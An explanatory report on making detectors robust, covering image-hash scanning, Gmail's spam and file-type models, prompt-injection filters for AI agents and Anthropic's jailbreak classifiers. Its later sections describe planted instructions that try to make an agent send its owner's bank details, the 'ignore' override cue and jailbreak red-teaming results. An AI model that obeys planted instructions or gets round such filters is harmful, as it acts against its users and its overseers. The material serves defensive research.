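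### Image scanning in 2025 and 2026

Apple has not revived its 2021 proposal, but NeuralHash remains on its devices for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed. A newer version appeared on Macs in early 2024, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that its false positive rates were very similar to the earlier version's.

The main political dispute is in the European Union, where the European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that would let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. In October 2025, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the Danish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, proposed dropping mandatory detection orders. It cited persistent concerns about fundamental rights, security and the reliability of the technology. A temporary law that allowed voluntary scanning lapsed in April 2026, after the European Parliament rejected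 an extension by one vote. The EU restored it in July, and it runs until April 2028.

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the permanent law. They still disagreed about whether companies could look for new abuse images and signs of grooming, and whether scanning should require a judge's approval and target particular suspects. The German report *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* describes a proposal for "search plans", in which companies would apparently set out their scanning technology and safeguards against errors.

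In an open letter before talks on 2 December, more than 600 security and privacy experts urged the EU to limit detection to suspects identified by a judicial authority. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports their argument that perceptual hashes are easy to evade and could lead to false accusations. They also doubted that anyone could build a detector of new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, disagrees. Its chief technology officer has called such objections misconceptions about how detection works, and its head of policy says limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse.

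Excluding encrypted messages from scanning would also make the scanner harder for attackers to study. To scan those messages, a company would have to put the hash function on every phone, as Apple planned. For unencrypted images, it can run the check on its own servers and limit how often anyone queries it. That protection is weaker for PhotoDNA, because anyone can already compute its fingerprints on their own computer.

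## Gmail's spam and file-type models, where robustness helped

Google made two of Gmail's models harder to fool with little or no apparent loss of accuracy. In 2023, Google reported that a new way of converting words into numbers had helped its spam filter catch more spam while flagging less legitimate mail. Google has also hardened the model that chooses a malware scanner for each attachment, apparently with little loss of accuracy.

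### How RETVec reads a disguised word

Spammers disguise words so that people can read them but a filter can't. Google (2023) lists look-alike characters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing, which adds extra words to a message. Disguised words are a problem for most text classifiers, which split text into words or parts of words and look each one up in a fixed vocabulary instead of reading individual letters. A disguised word isn't in the vocabulary, so the classifier gets an unknown word or a string of unfamiliar fragments.

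*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder that needs no vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, giving 384 digits in total. A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters then compresses these into 256 numbers, which go to the classifier.

The binary digits alone don't show that two characters look alike. The Latin letter "e" is number 101 in Unicode, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is number 1,077. Deleting a letter also shifts every later letter by one place. The small network therefore has to learn which spellings belong together.

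Its training data contained 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages and 8.88 million random strings. Bursztein and colleagues made 20 copies of each and altered 16 of them, making at most four changes per word and affecting up to a quarter of its length. The 22 kinds of change included deletions, insertions, swaps and look-alike characters. Each training batch contained pairs of versions of the same word, and the network learned to give similar outputs for these and dissimilar outputs for different words.

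The changes were random rather than chosen to do the most damage, so this is not adversarial training as defined earlier. This stage also used no spam labels, so nothing in it trained the network to classify more or fewer messages as spam.

The table compares encoders on news stories in four categories. The two accuracy columns are averages over three kinds of classifier. The last column is the average success rate of three letter-level attacks against one of those classifiers, a small transformer.

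| Encoder | Accuracy, no misspellings | Accuracy, every word misspelled | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece, which splits words into parts | 91.8% | 51.5% | 71.3% |
| fastText, which uses letter sequences | 92.8% | 59.7% | 56.3% |
| RETVec without its trained network | 91.0% | 68.5% | 45.6% |
| RETVec | 92.6% | 81.2% | 44.8% |

RETVec was slightly more accurate than SentencePiece on ordinary text and much more accurate on misspelled text. Its trained network helped a lot with random misspellings but hardly at all against attacks that search for damaging changes. Most of the protection against those attacks came from reading characters directly, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded.

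### What Google reported for Gmail

Google reported that replacing the spam filter's previous encoder with RETVec improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced the false alarm rate by 19.4%, and cut the model's time on TPUs, Google's specialised chips for machine learning, by 83%. Outsiders can't check these figures.

Bursztein and colleagues report an internal test in which they replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in a version of Gmail's model and kept everything else constant. At a false alarm rate of 0.80%, detection rose by about 0.51 percentage points. The 38% is that gain as a share of the spam the old version had missed. Together, these two figures imply that detection rose from about 98.7% to 99.2%. By the earlier retry formula, a spammer sending independent messages would need about 120 attempts on average to get one through, compared with 75 before.

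The size of the gain in the live service is less clear. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* reports that missed spam fell by nearly 18%, less than half the reduction in the internal test. Both figures still show an improvement, and the internal test compared the two versions at the same false alarm rate, so a lower threshold can't explain its result.

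Some of the gain may have come from better handling of multiple languages rather than from robustness. In the public tests, RETVec beat SentencePiece by less than one point on two English collections, but by 3.2 and 4.1 points on two multilingual ones. Gmail's users write in many languages, so a better multilingual encoder would help even if no spammer disguised a word.

The hardened model uses less computation, which is unusual. RETVec let Google make the main model smaller, and the reduced computation would also make frequent updates easier.

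### How a routing error defeats a malware scanner

Magika identifies an attachment's file type, such as a PDF or a Windows program, but doesn't judge whether the file is malicious. Gmail uses the file type to block forbidden attachments and to choose specialised malware scanners, which would take too many resources to run on every file (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, *Magika*, 2024). Gmail's attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that Magika sent the scanners for Microsoft Office documents several million files a day that other identification methods would have missed.

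The first version of Magika distinguished 113 file types, with an average F1 score of 99%. To stay fast, it read only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers might be able to fool it. The public version now covers more than 200 types, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025).

A routing error can defeat a good scanner. Suppose the right scanner catches a share $D_R$ of malicious PDFs, the wrong one catches a share $D_W$, and Magika sends a share $r$ to the wrong one. The overall detection rate is

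$$D = (1-r)D_R + rD_W$$

If the right scanner catches 95% of malicious files and the wrong one catches 5%, a routing error rate of 1% leaves overall detection at about 94%. An attacker who raises the error rate to 90% cuts detection to 14% without fooling the PDF scanner.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that such errors were easy to cause. They altered parts of a file that can change without affecting what the file does. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify the file in 90% of cases, across seven common file formats. Gmail ran the same model that Google had published, so an attacker could prepare the changes on an exact copy.

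With Gmail's permission, the researchers also sent an altered malicious PDF to an account they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. The attack also had to get past other checks, including rules based on file names and older methods of identifying files. Magika's error rate under attack is therefore higher than the rate at which malware would get through Gmail.

### Hardening the file-type model

Nasr and colleagues tested adversarial training as one defence. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered accuracy on unmodified files from 99% to 97%, which tripled the number of errors. Training against changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the model had trained on still succeeded almost every time. The researchers rejected this defence because even a small drop in accuracy would affect millions of users.

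Another defence was to make Gmail's private model different from the public one. Retraining it from a different random start cut the success rate of a 10-byte attack from 90% to 35% if the attacker had only one substitute model to practise on. An attacker could recover most of the lost success by training many substitutes and finding byte changes that fooled all of them. This attack also worked when the defence changed the model's structure or which bytes it read.

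The chosen defence scrambles the bytes before they reach the model. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES encryption to each, using a secret key. The model learns to identify file types from the scrambled blocks. Someone without the key can't tell how a change to the file will alter the model's input, so changes that fool a substitute model may not fool Gmail's.

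After this change, an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models needed to alter 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time. With the invented scanner rates above, if 20% of files were misrouted, overall detection would be 77%, compared with 14% before the change. Google deployed the defence in Gmail.

Nasr and colleagues write that one round of scrambling doesn't heavily affect accuracy on unmodified files, but they plot the loss without giving a number. More rounds reduced accuracy significantly. One round adds less than a microsecond of processing per file.

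Scrambling doesn't account for all of the difference between 13 and 50 bytes, because the attacker had an exact copy of the model before the defence and only substitutes afterwards. But a well-resourced attacker could still succeed with substitutes until the researchers added scrambling. The defence still depends on secrecy, since someone who obtained the key and the model could attack it directly. An attacker who queried the live system would also do better than one who relied on substitutes.

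The number of altered bytes doesn't set a firm limit either, because many file formats leave room for more than 1,000 bytes that an attacker can change freely, and enough changes can cause errors even if they are random.

### Why the cost was small

One possible explanation is that both defences dealt with changes that reveal little about whether an input is harmful. Let $y$ be the correct label, $z$ the part of an input that a defence makes the model ignore, and $r$ everything else. Ignoring $z$ costs little if

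$$P(y \mid r, z) \approx P(y \mid r)$$

That is, given $r$, the probability of each label barely depends on $z$. For RETVec, $r$ would be the intended words and $z$ their exact spelling.

Taken literally, this doesn't fit spam very well, because a disguised word is itself a sign of spam. Suppose 1,000 emails contain the word "invoice" in its normal spelling, and 100 of them are spam. Another 100 emails spell it with look-alike letters, and 99 of those are spam. A filter that treated the two spellings as identical would lose a very strong clue, because it would estimate from the word alone that any of these emails had an 18% chance of being spam.

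RETVec can preserve some of this clue because it gives the two spellings similar but not identical numbers. A classifier can learn that both mean "invoice" and still respond to the difference. Bursztein and colleagues did not test whether Gmail's filter does this. If it does, that would explain why robustness did less harm than in Tsipras and colleagues' toy model. The robust classifier in that model had to give up useful clues, whereas RETVec mainly helps the classifier recover a clue that the spammer tried to hide.

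Results from other language tasks offer weak support for the idea that ignoring spelling hurts performance more when exact word forms matter. On GLUE, a set of general language tests, a larger model scored 79.1 with RETVec and 79.6 with SentencePiece. One of the largest drops with RETVec was in judging whether sentences were grammatical, where the score fell from 50.7 to 47.9. However, more than half of that drop also appeared without RETVec's trained network, so training on misspellings can't fully explain it.

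A more important factor seems to be that spammers already disguised their words, so Gmail's ordinary spam included adversarial examples. A filter that handled them better would also catch more ordinary spam. In most of the malware experiments, researchers created the adversarial files themselves, and learning to catch those files didn't necessarily help detect other malware. Legitimate senders also misspell words, so training on misspellings may have helped the filter recognize legitimate mail, which would fit the drop in false alarms.

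It also helps if the defender can list the changes in advance, but that isn't enough if the model can't match a disguised character to the original. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, the winning teams caught 97.7% of it when they knew which alterations to expect. Look-alike characters were the hardest to handle, with a detection rate of 49.2% unless the detector first converted them to standard ones. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found a similar weakness in a spam detector built on BERT, a widely used language model. The detector resisted visible edits, but its accuracy fell to 41.3% with look-alike characters.

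Magika fits the explanation less well. Nasr and colleagues developed the attack themselves and don't report that criminals were using it. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy by more than nine points, even though the attack was precisely limited to changing 15 bytes. The bytes a real attacker can safely alter should reveal little about a file's type, but the training attack could apparently alter any byte the model read, including those that identify the format. If so, the training would have made the model rely less on useful evidence, as training on unrealistic attacks did for some network traffic detectors. Training on realistic attacks had lowered accuracy much less for detectors that read raw malware bytes.

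Scrambling avoided this loss because it hid information from the attacker without removing much that the model needed. One round always turns the same block into the same scrambled block, so typical patterns in a file format can remain recognisable. Accuracy fell much more when each block's result also depended on earlier blocks. Nasr and colleagues suspect that their defence worked well because file types differ so much, and they warn that it may reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. Separating malware from harmless programs of the same type is probably one such task.

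Only RETVec improved both robustness and ordinary detection. Nasr and colleagues' defence protected Magika from altered files but did not make it better at identifying unaltered ones. A defence can improve both only if attackers already use the changes it protects against and it helps the model recover evidence that those changes hide. Keyword stuffing meets only the first condition, because the added words are real words that also appear in legitimate mail. When Fleshman and colleagues made spam filters ignore words that suggest a message is harmless, adding those words no longer helped spam get through, but the filters missed more unmodified spam.

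## Filters that guard language models

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents often add classifiers that check the language model's inputs and outputs. Some check the user's prompt or the model's reply, usually to catch requests for dangerous information. Others check the web pages, emails and files that an agent retrieves during a task. These are meant to detect indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a document for the agent to follow. For example, an attacker might write an email instructing the agent to send its owner's bank details to a stranger.

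When a filter that guards a language model raises a false alarm, it blocks a legitimate question or deletes text that an agent needs. False alarms and missed attacks are both hard to avoid because people can phrase the same request in many ways, and a sentence that is harmless in one place may be malicious in another. "Pay £200 to this account" is normal in a bill that the user asked an agent to pay, but not in a hotel review. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) report in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* that attackers who adapt to a defence can generally evade existing filters.

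### Harmless text with suspicious words

Some filters flag harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls this problem over-defence. Prompt injections often tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, so a filter may learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack. One leading filter, from Protect AI, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

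To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three such words. They found candidate words by comparing how common each word was in attacks and in ordinary prompts, and three people with security expertise helped narrow the list. A language model then wrote the sentences, and the researchers checked that none contained an attack.

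Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, but all four open-source filters in the test flagged more than 40% of them, which put their accuracy below 60%. Two other filters, Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 3, did much better on NotInject but missed too many real attacks. Li and Liu compare the scores with the 50% expected from random guessing, but a filter that never flags anything would score 100%.

Li and Liu's own filter, InjecGuard, includes a step to find and correct these biases. After ordinary training, they gave the filter every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and trained the filter again.

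InjecGuard averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless text and NotInject, 30.8% better than the best earlier open-source filter. This average is hard to interpret, because a filter that flagged nothing would still average 67%, scoring 0% on attacks and 100% on the other two.

Over-defence can make a filter less robust as well as less accurate. If a filter relies on the word "ignore", an attacker can evade it by avoiding the word, while a programmer who has no reason to avoid it may be flagged. Making the filter less dependent on such words could reduce both false alarms and evasion, much as RETVec seems to have done for Gmail.

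Newer results suggest that passing a test like NotInject isn't enough. Liu and colleagues tested InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard, as a filter for agents based on the language model GPT-4o-mini, using two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short and cover banking, workplace chat and travel, while AgentDyn's are longer and more complex. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed when not under attack, and how often an adaptive attacker succeeded.

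| Filter | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

PIGuard halved the success rate of attacks on both benchmarks, but on AgentDyn it also more than halved the number of tasks the agent completed. With Protect AI's filter, the agent completed no AgentDyn tasks. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and Liu and colleagues note that the most advanced models are getting better at recognising planted instructions by themselves. They expect many developers to keep using cheaper models that still need a filter.

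### Training on evasions, a little or a lot

Liu and colleagues designed a filter that takes account of context. It judges each sentence in a retrieved document separately and deletes those it considers malicious before the agent sees the document. Let $\phi$ be a fixed model that turns text into a list of numbers. For a user's request $q$ and a document $s$, the filter describes sentence $s_j$ by two such lists:

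$$\phi(s_j) \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s \text{ without } s_j)$$

The filter builds two representations of each sentence, one of the sentence alone and one of what it adds to the request and the rest of the document. A small neural network then estimates the probability that the sentence is malicious. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with the full filter but only 16.7% when the filter couldn't use the surrounding text.

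They then hardened the filter by training it on a mixture of original and altered attacks:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss on the original data, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on data in which the attacks are altered to evade detection. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of the altered data, so $\alpha = 0.01$ gives them a weight of 1%.

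Liu and colleagues altered the attacks in two ways. One was to change the lists of numbers directly, in whatever direction most increased the filter's loss, though the result might not correspond to any sentence. The other was to have a language model paraphrase each planted instruction in seven styles. The paraphrases were real text, but they were not written to fool this particular filter.

The study measured outcomes for the agent and didn't count the sentences the filter flagged, so it reports no detection or false alarm rates. The closest substitute for a false alarm rate is the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack, which falls when the filter deletes text the agent needs. The success rates of standard and adaptive attacks roughly indicate how many unmodified and rephrased attacks, respectively, the filter missed. But an attack can also fail because the agent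 doesn't follow it, or because the filter has deleted so much that the agent can't do anything.

Each cell in the next table gives the result for training on altered numbers, followed by the result for training on paraphrases. The table omits standard attacks on AgentDojo because none succeeded at any value of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo adaptive attacks succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn standard attacks succeeded | AgentDyn adaptive attacks succeeded |
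|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.001 | 58.3 / 58.8% | 7.6 / 8.1% | 27.3 / 27.8% | 2.9 / 3.1% | 10.7 / 10.4% |
| 0.005 | 57.7 / 57.1% | 6.6 / 6.6% | 26.3 / 26.7% | 1.7 / 2.1% | 8.1 / 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 49.4 / 50.5% | 4.2 / 3.8% | 24.7 / 26.1% | 1.9 / 1.5% | 6.9 / 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 44.0 / 41.7% | 2.1 / 0.0% | 7.0 / 3.3% | 1.2 / 1.7% | 2.9 / 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 44.0 / 24.6% | 1.9 / 0.0% | 6.7 / 0.0% | 1.4 / 1.8% | 2.4 / 1.2% |
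| 0.4 | 41.5 / 20.5% | 2.1 / 0.0% | 5.0 / 0.0% | 1.7 / 2.4% | 2.0 / 0.5% |

On AgentDojo, raising $\alpha$ to 0.01 roughly halved the success rate of adaptive attacks and lowered the agent's task completion rate by seven or eight percentage points. Higher values quickly made the agent much less useful. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and paraphrases, very few attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no AgentDyn tasks, so this was not much of a security gain.

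Surprisingly, hardening seems to have made the filter worse in both respects on AgentDyn at $\alpha = 0.001$. The agent's task completion rate fell by nine percentage points, and the success rate of adaptive attacks rose by about two. The drop in task completion is larger than the variation between training runs, but the rise in successful attacks is only about as large. Judging from the percentages, the benchmark has only about 60 tasks, so the nine-point drop amounts to five or six tasks.

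The altered attacks probably didn't cause this drop, since they made up only a thousandth of the loss. For $\alpha = 0$, Liu and colleagues used the original filter unchanged, but every hardened version started from one copy of that filter and went through three more rounds of training. The extra training or the choice of starting copy could explain the difference. Comparing the hardened versions with each other is fairer. When $\alpha$ rose from 0.001 to 0.01, adaptive attacks on AgentDyn succeeded about four points less often, and the agent completed only two or three points fewer tasks.

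The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. The next table compares the original filter with one trained on paraphrases at $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Kind of task | Tasks completed, before and after | Adaptive attacks succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.2% → 56.3% | 5.6% → 0.0% |
| Workplace chat (Slack) | 66.7% → 57.1% | 14.3% → 0.0% |
| Travel | 50.0% → 11.7% | 4.3% → 0.0% |
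| GitHub, a site for sharing code | 50.0% → 5.0% | 8.3% → 4.3% |
| Shopping | 20.0% → 0.0% | 3.3% → 0.0% |
| Daily life | 40.0% → 5.0% | 14.0% → 0.7% |

In banking, hardening stopped all the adaptive attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. On GitHub, it stopped only about half of them and made the agent almost useless. Liu and colleagues had modelled the training data on the first three kinds of task but not the last three. That can't be the whole explanation, because hardening also did serious harm in travel, one of the first three. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing $\alpha$ separately for each use.

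Hardening and a stricter threshold both make a filter delete more text, but a moderate change of threshold would probably not have matched the effect of hardening. Liu and colleagues tried three thresholds on the original filter with another agent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Between thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo stayed between 10.2% and 10.6%. A more extreme threshold might have matched hardening. Neural networks often give scores close to 0 or 1, and then only a large change of threshold affects many decisions.

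Training on altered numbers worked about as well as training on paraphrases, at least for small values of $\alpha$. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar result for botnet detectors, where training on unrealistic examples worked about as well as training on realistic ones.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets it to answer a question it would normally refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described filters that Anthropic had built to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. They focused on these because someone without expertise who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to many questions.

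The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes examples of both kinds. The developers then translate, rephrase and otherwise vary these examples, and add jailbreaks generated by another model.

Like adversarial training, training on altered examples prepares a filter for attempts to fool it. But Sharma and colleagues altered both harmful and harmless examples, while Al-Dujaili and colleagues altered only malware. A filter that is also trained on translated harmless questions should be less likely to treat translation as a sign of an attack.

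One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the reply while the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete reply will be harmful. It stops the reply as soon as this passes a threshold $\tau$, so it blocks a reply of $T$ tokens if

$$\max_{1\le t\le T} p_t > \tau$$

A single high estimate is enough to cut off a long, harmless answer, so the developers have to train the classifier not to react too strongly to an isolated phrase. Part of its training uses the highest estimate in an answer.

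The first prototype, in which Sharma and colleagues put robustness first, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They considered this rate impractical. For an improved version, they greatly expanded the list of allowed topics, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training examples more. It covered the same dangers and refused about 1.74% of the traffic.

Higher thresholds alone don't explain the improvement. The researchers reran a random tenth of the prompts that testers had used to attack the prototype. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training and no filters, 2% with the prototype's input classifier added, and 0.5% with both of its classifiers. The improved version let even fewer through while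 refusing far less ordinary traffic. This comparison favours the improved version, though, because the testers had designed their prompts to get past the prototype.

Sharma and colleagues also trained a version of their filters to block only information about chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the variations in its training data. The model refused 14% of these attempts without the filters and more than 95% with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. The rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so students and chemists will have been wrongly refused more often than average.

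They chose the thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. Under limits of this kind, detection generally improved with a larger classifier, more training data and more kinds of variation. A stricter threshold can't explain these improvements, so they are better evidence than the prototype's results that training for robustness helped. However, the test consisted of jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show whether the filters also became better at catching plainly worded harmful questions.

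To limit the extra computation, Sharma and colleagues built their filters for chemical weapons from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one the filters protected. The filters still added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the protected model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Its main component is an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Running this on everything would take a lot of computation, so a lighter classifier screens all the traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. Some of the classifiers are probes, which read the language model's internal activity and so need little computation of their own. The complete system uses a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier alone would need. The new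 overhead can't be calculated by dividing the 2025 filters' 23.7% by forty, because those filters had a different design.

An invented example shows how two stages can reduce both computation and false alarms. Suppose the light classifier passes on 99% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, and the heavy one then blocks 98% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Together they have the rates

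$$D = 0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 97\%, \qquad F = 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.05\%$$

The heavy classifier runs on only about 5% of the traffic. But an attacker who gets past either stage evades the whole filter, as with the rule that flags an image only if two hash functions match.

### Thousands of hours without a general bypass

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get the model to answer ten dangerous questions. About 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and surveys that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that this may be an overestimate because it relies partly on hours the testers reported themselves.

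Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer only had to be half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. When the answers had to be equally detailed, no report contained more than five, and no tester got more than six across all their reports. One report had looked like a complete success, but a software error had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged its reply.

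Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the successor. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system.

These numbers are unusual because they measure hours of skilled work, while most studies of other detectors counted queries or success rates. Both counts stopped when the testing stopped, so they give only a lower limit on the time needed for a bypass. The smaller number for the successor therefore doesn't mean that it was easier to break.

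A rough calculation shows how high that limit is. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate, and finding one takes $m$ hours on average, the probability of finding none in $H$ hours is $e^{-H/m}$. This falls below 5% when

$$m < \frac{H}{\ln 20} \approx \frac{H}{3}$$

Based on the results, the average for the prototype is unlikely to be below about 1,580 hours, or below about 1,080 if the true number of hours was at the bottom of the estimated range. For the successor, the lower limit is about 570 hours.

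The rate probably isn't constant, because people get better with practice. If active testers accounted for nearly all the hours, they averaged about 26 hours each. A small team that worked on the same system for months might find a universal jailbreak in far less total time than these figures suggest. But real attackers would lack some help that Anthropic gave its testers, including a description of the system's design and feedback on which of their submitted answers were detailed enough.

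It's also hard to tell how much of the prototype's resistance came from robustness, because a filter that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic will stop many attacks just by refusing so much. Nobody paid a similar group to attack a less robust filter with the same refusal rate, which is the comparison we would need. The successor's results are more convincing on this point because it survived more than a thousand hours of attack while refusing very little ordinary traffic. But the two tests may have used different testers, questions and protected models, so comparing them can't show which changes to the filters mattered.

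The bar for success was also high, and testers often got answers to single questions without meeting it. More than 30 reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question, and four contained one to the hardest. Some of these answers may have been less useful than they looked, because the testers behind many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading system. Still, an attacker who needs only one answer would have needed much less time. The earlier formula for the average number of retries applies to that attacker, not to someone who needs a whole series of answers.

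Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple model of a process that has $N$ independent steps. They assume that an attacker as good as their best tester has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one. The probability of getting detailed answers about all of them is

$$0.6^N$$

which is only about 0.6% for ten steps. But the model assumes that every step is equally difficult, and an attacker who gets a poor answer on one step can try again or look elsewhere. The calculation explains why universal jailbreaks are a sensible target for the defence, but not how likely anyone is to succeed.

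### Repairing the filter after an attack

A developer can also wait for attacks to appear and then retrain the filter quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning a filter on a few examples of each new jailbreak, plus many similar ones that a language model generated from them (a step called proliferation). The retrained filter blocked many more attacks of the kinds it had seen and some of kinds it hadn't, but refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

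This approach lets the filter learn from what attackers actually do, so the developer doesn't have to predict attacks. It seems well suited to filters like Liu and colleagues', where preparing for too many possible evasions made the agent useless.

Its value depends on how quickly the developer notices a successful attack. Suppose attackers need $H$ hours on average to find a bypass, and the developer needs $R$ hours to notice and close it. If the attackers then start again from the beginning, the share of time when a bypass is available is

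$$\frac{R}{H+R}$$

If finding a bypass takes 100 hours and closing it takes 25, attackers have a working bypass 20% of the time. Either doubling the time it takes to find one or halving the time it takes to close it reduces this to about 11%. A developer who can close bypasses twice as fast at little expense may therefore prefer that to doubling the time it takes to find them.

The formula is too optimistic if attackers save up several bypasses or use one without being noticed. A jailbreak that many people share should be easier to notice than one that a careful attacker keeps private. Retraining can also reopen old gaps, as it can for malware detectors. Small increases in refusals can add up too. If each repair raised the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points, 50 repairs would add 0.5 percentage points, ten times the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues achieved.

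Rapid response also can't take back an answer the model has already given. If an attacker needs only ten minutes with a working jailbreak to save a full set of instructions for a weapon, it hardly matters whether the developer fixes the flaw in a day or a week. But a quick fix could prevent most of the harm when attackers send planted instructions to thousands of agents. The two approaches work well together. Sharma and colleagues designed their filters so that developers could update the constitution and generate new training data as new threats appear.

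## How to decide whether a more robust detector is worth its cost

Hardening a detector is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from adversarial inputs than it causes through additional errors on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues expressed this comparison as a formula and concluded that most companies should not build robust models yet. A defender can reach a different answer by using different numbers, but would first have to adapt the formula to detectors.

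### How much accuracy a defender can give up

Suppose a classifier has accuracy $A$ and hardening lowers it by $z$. A share $p$ of all inputs is adversarial. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and an error on an adversarial input costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every adversarial input fools the original model, while the hardened model gets adversarial inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. The two models do equal harm when

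$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the expected cost per input of the original model, and the right side is that of the hardened one. Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy that hardening can justify:

$$z = \frac{p\,c_a A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a p}$$

(Two later equations in the paper contain slips, a missing $z$ and a wrong sign, so this derivation uses only the first.)

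If the original model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are adversarial and all errors are equally harmful, the hardened model can lose up to 0.95 points of accuracy before it does more harm than the original. Out of 10,000 inputs, the original model misclassifies 495 ordinary inputs and all 100 adversarial ones, making 595 errors. A hardened model that is 94.05% accurate also makes 595 errors. If an adversarial error is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the permitted loss rises to 8.7 points.

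| Share of inputs that are adversarial | Equal costs | Adversarial errors cost 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
| 5% | 4.75 points | 32.8 points | 79.8 points |

When attacks are rare, the result depends mainly on the adversarial share multiplied by the relative cost. Raff and colleagues give lending as an example where the relative cost could be very high. A bank can often recover money it lent by mistake to an honest customer, but a fraudster may already have moved the loan to a country that won't cooperate.

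Training costs raise the bar further. Let $K$ be the extra cost of robust training divided by the number of predictions the model will make. If all errors cost the same amount $c$, hardening pays only when

$$c\,(pA - z) > K$$

Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million and the model makes 100 million predictions, so $K$ is one cent. With the numbers above and a loss of half a point, hardening saves money if an error costs more than about $2.22. If the loss is 0.95 points or more, hardening loses money however much an error costs.

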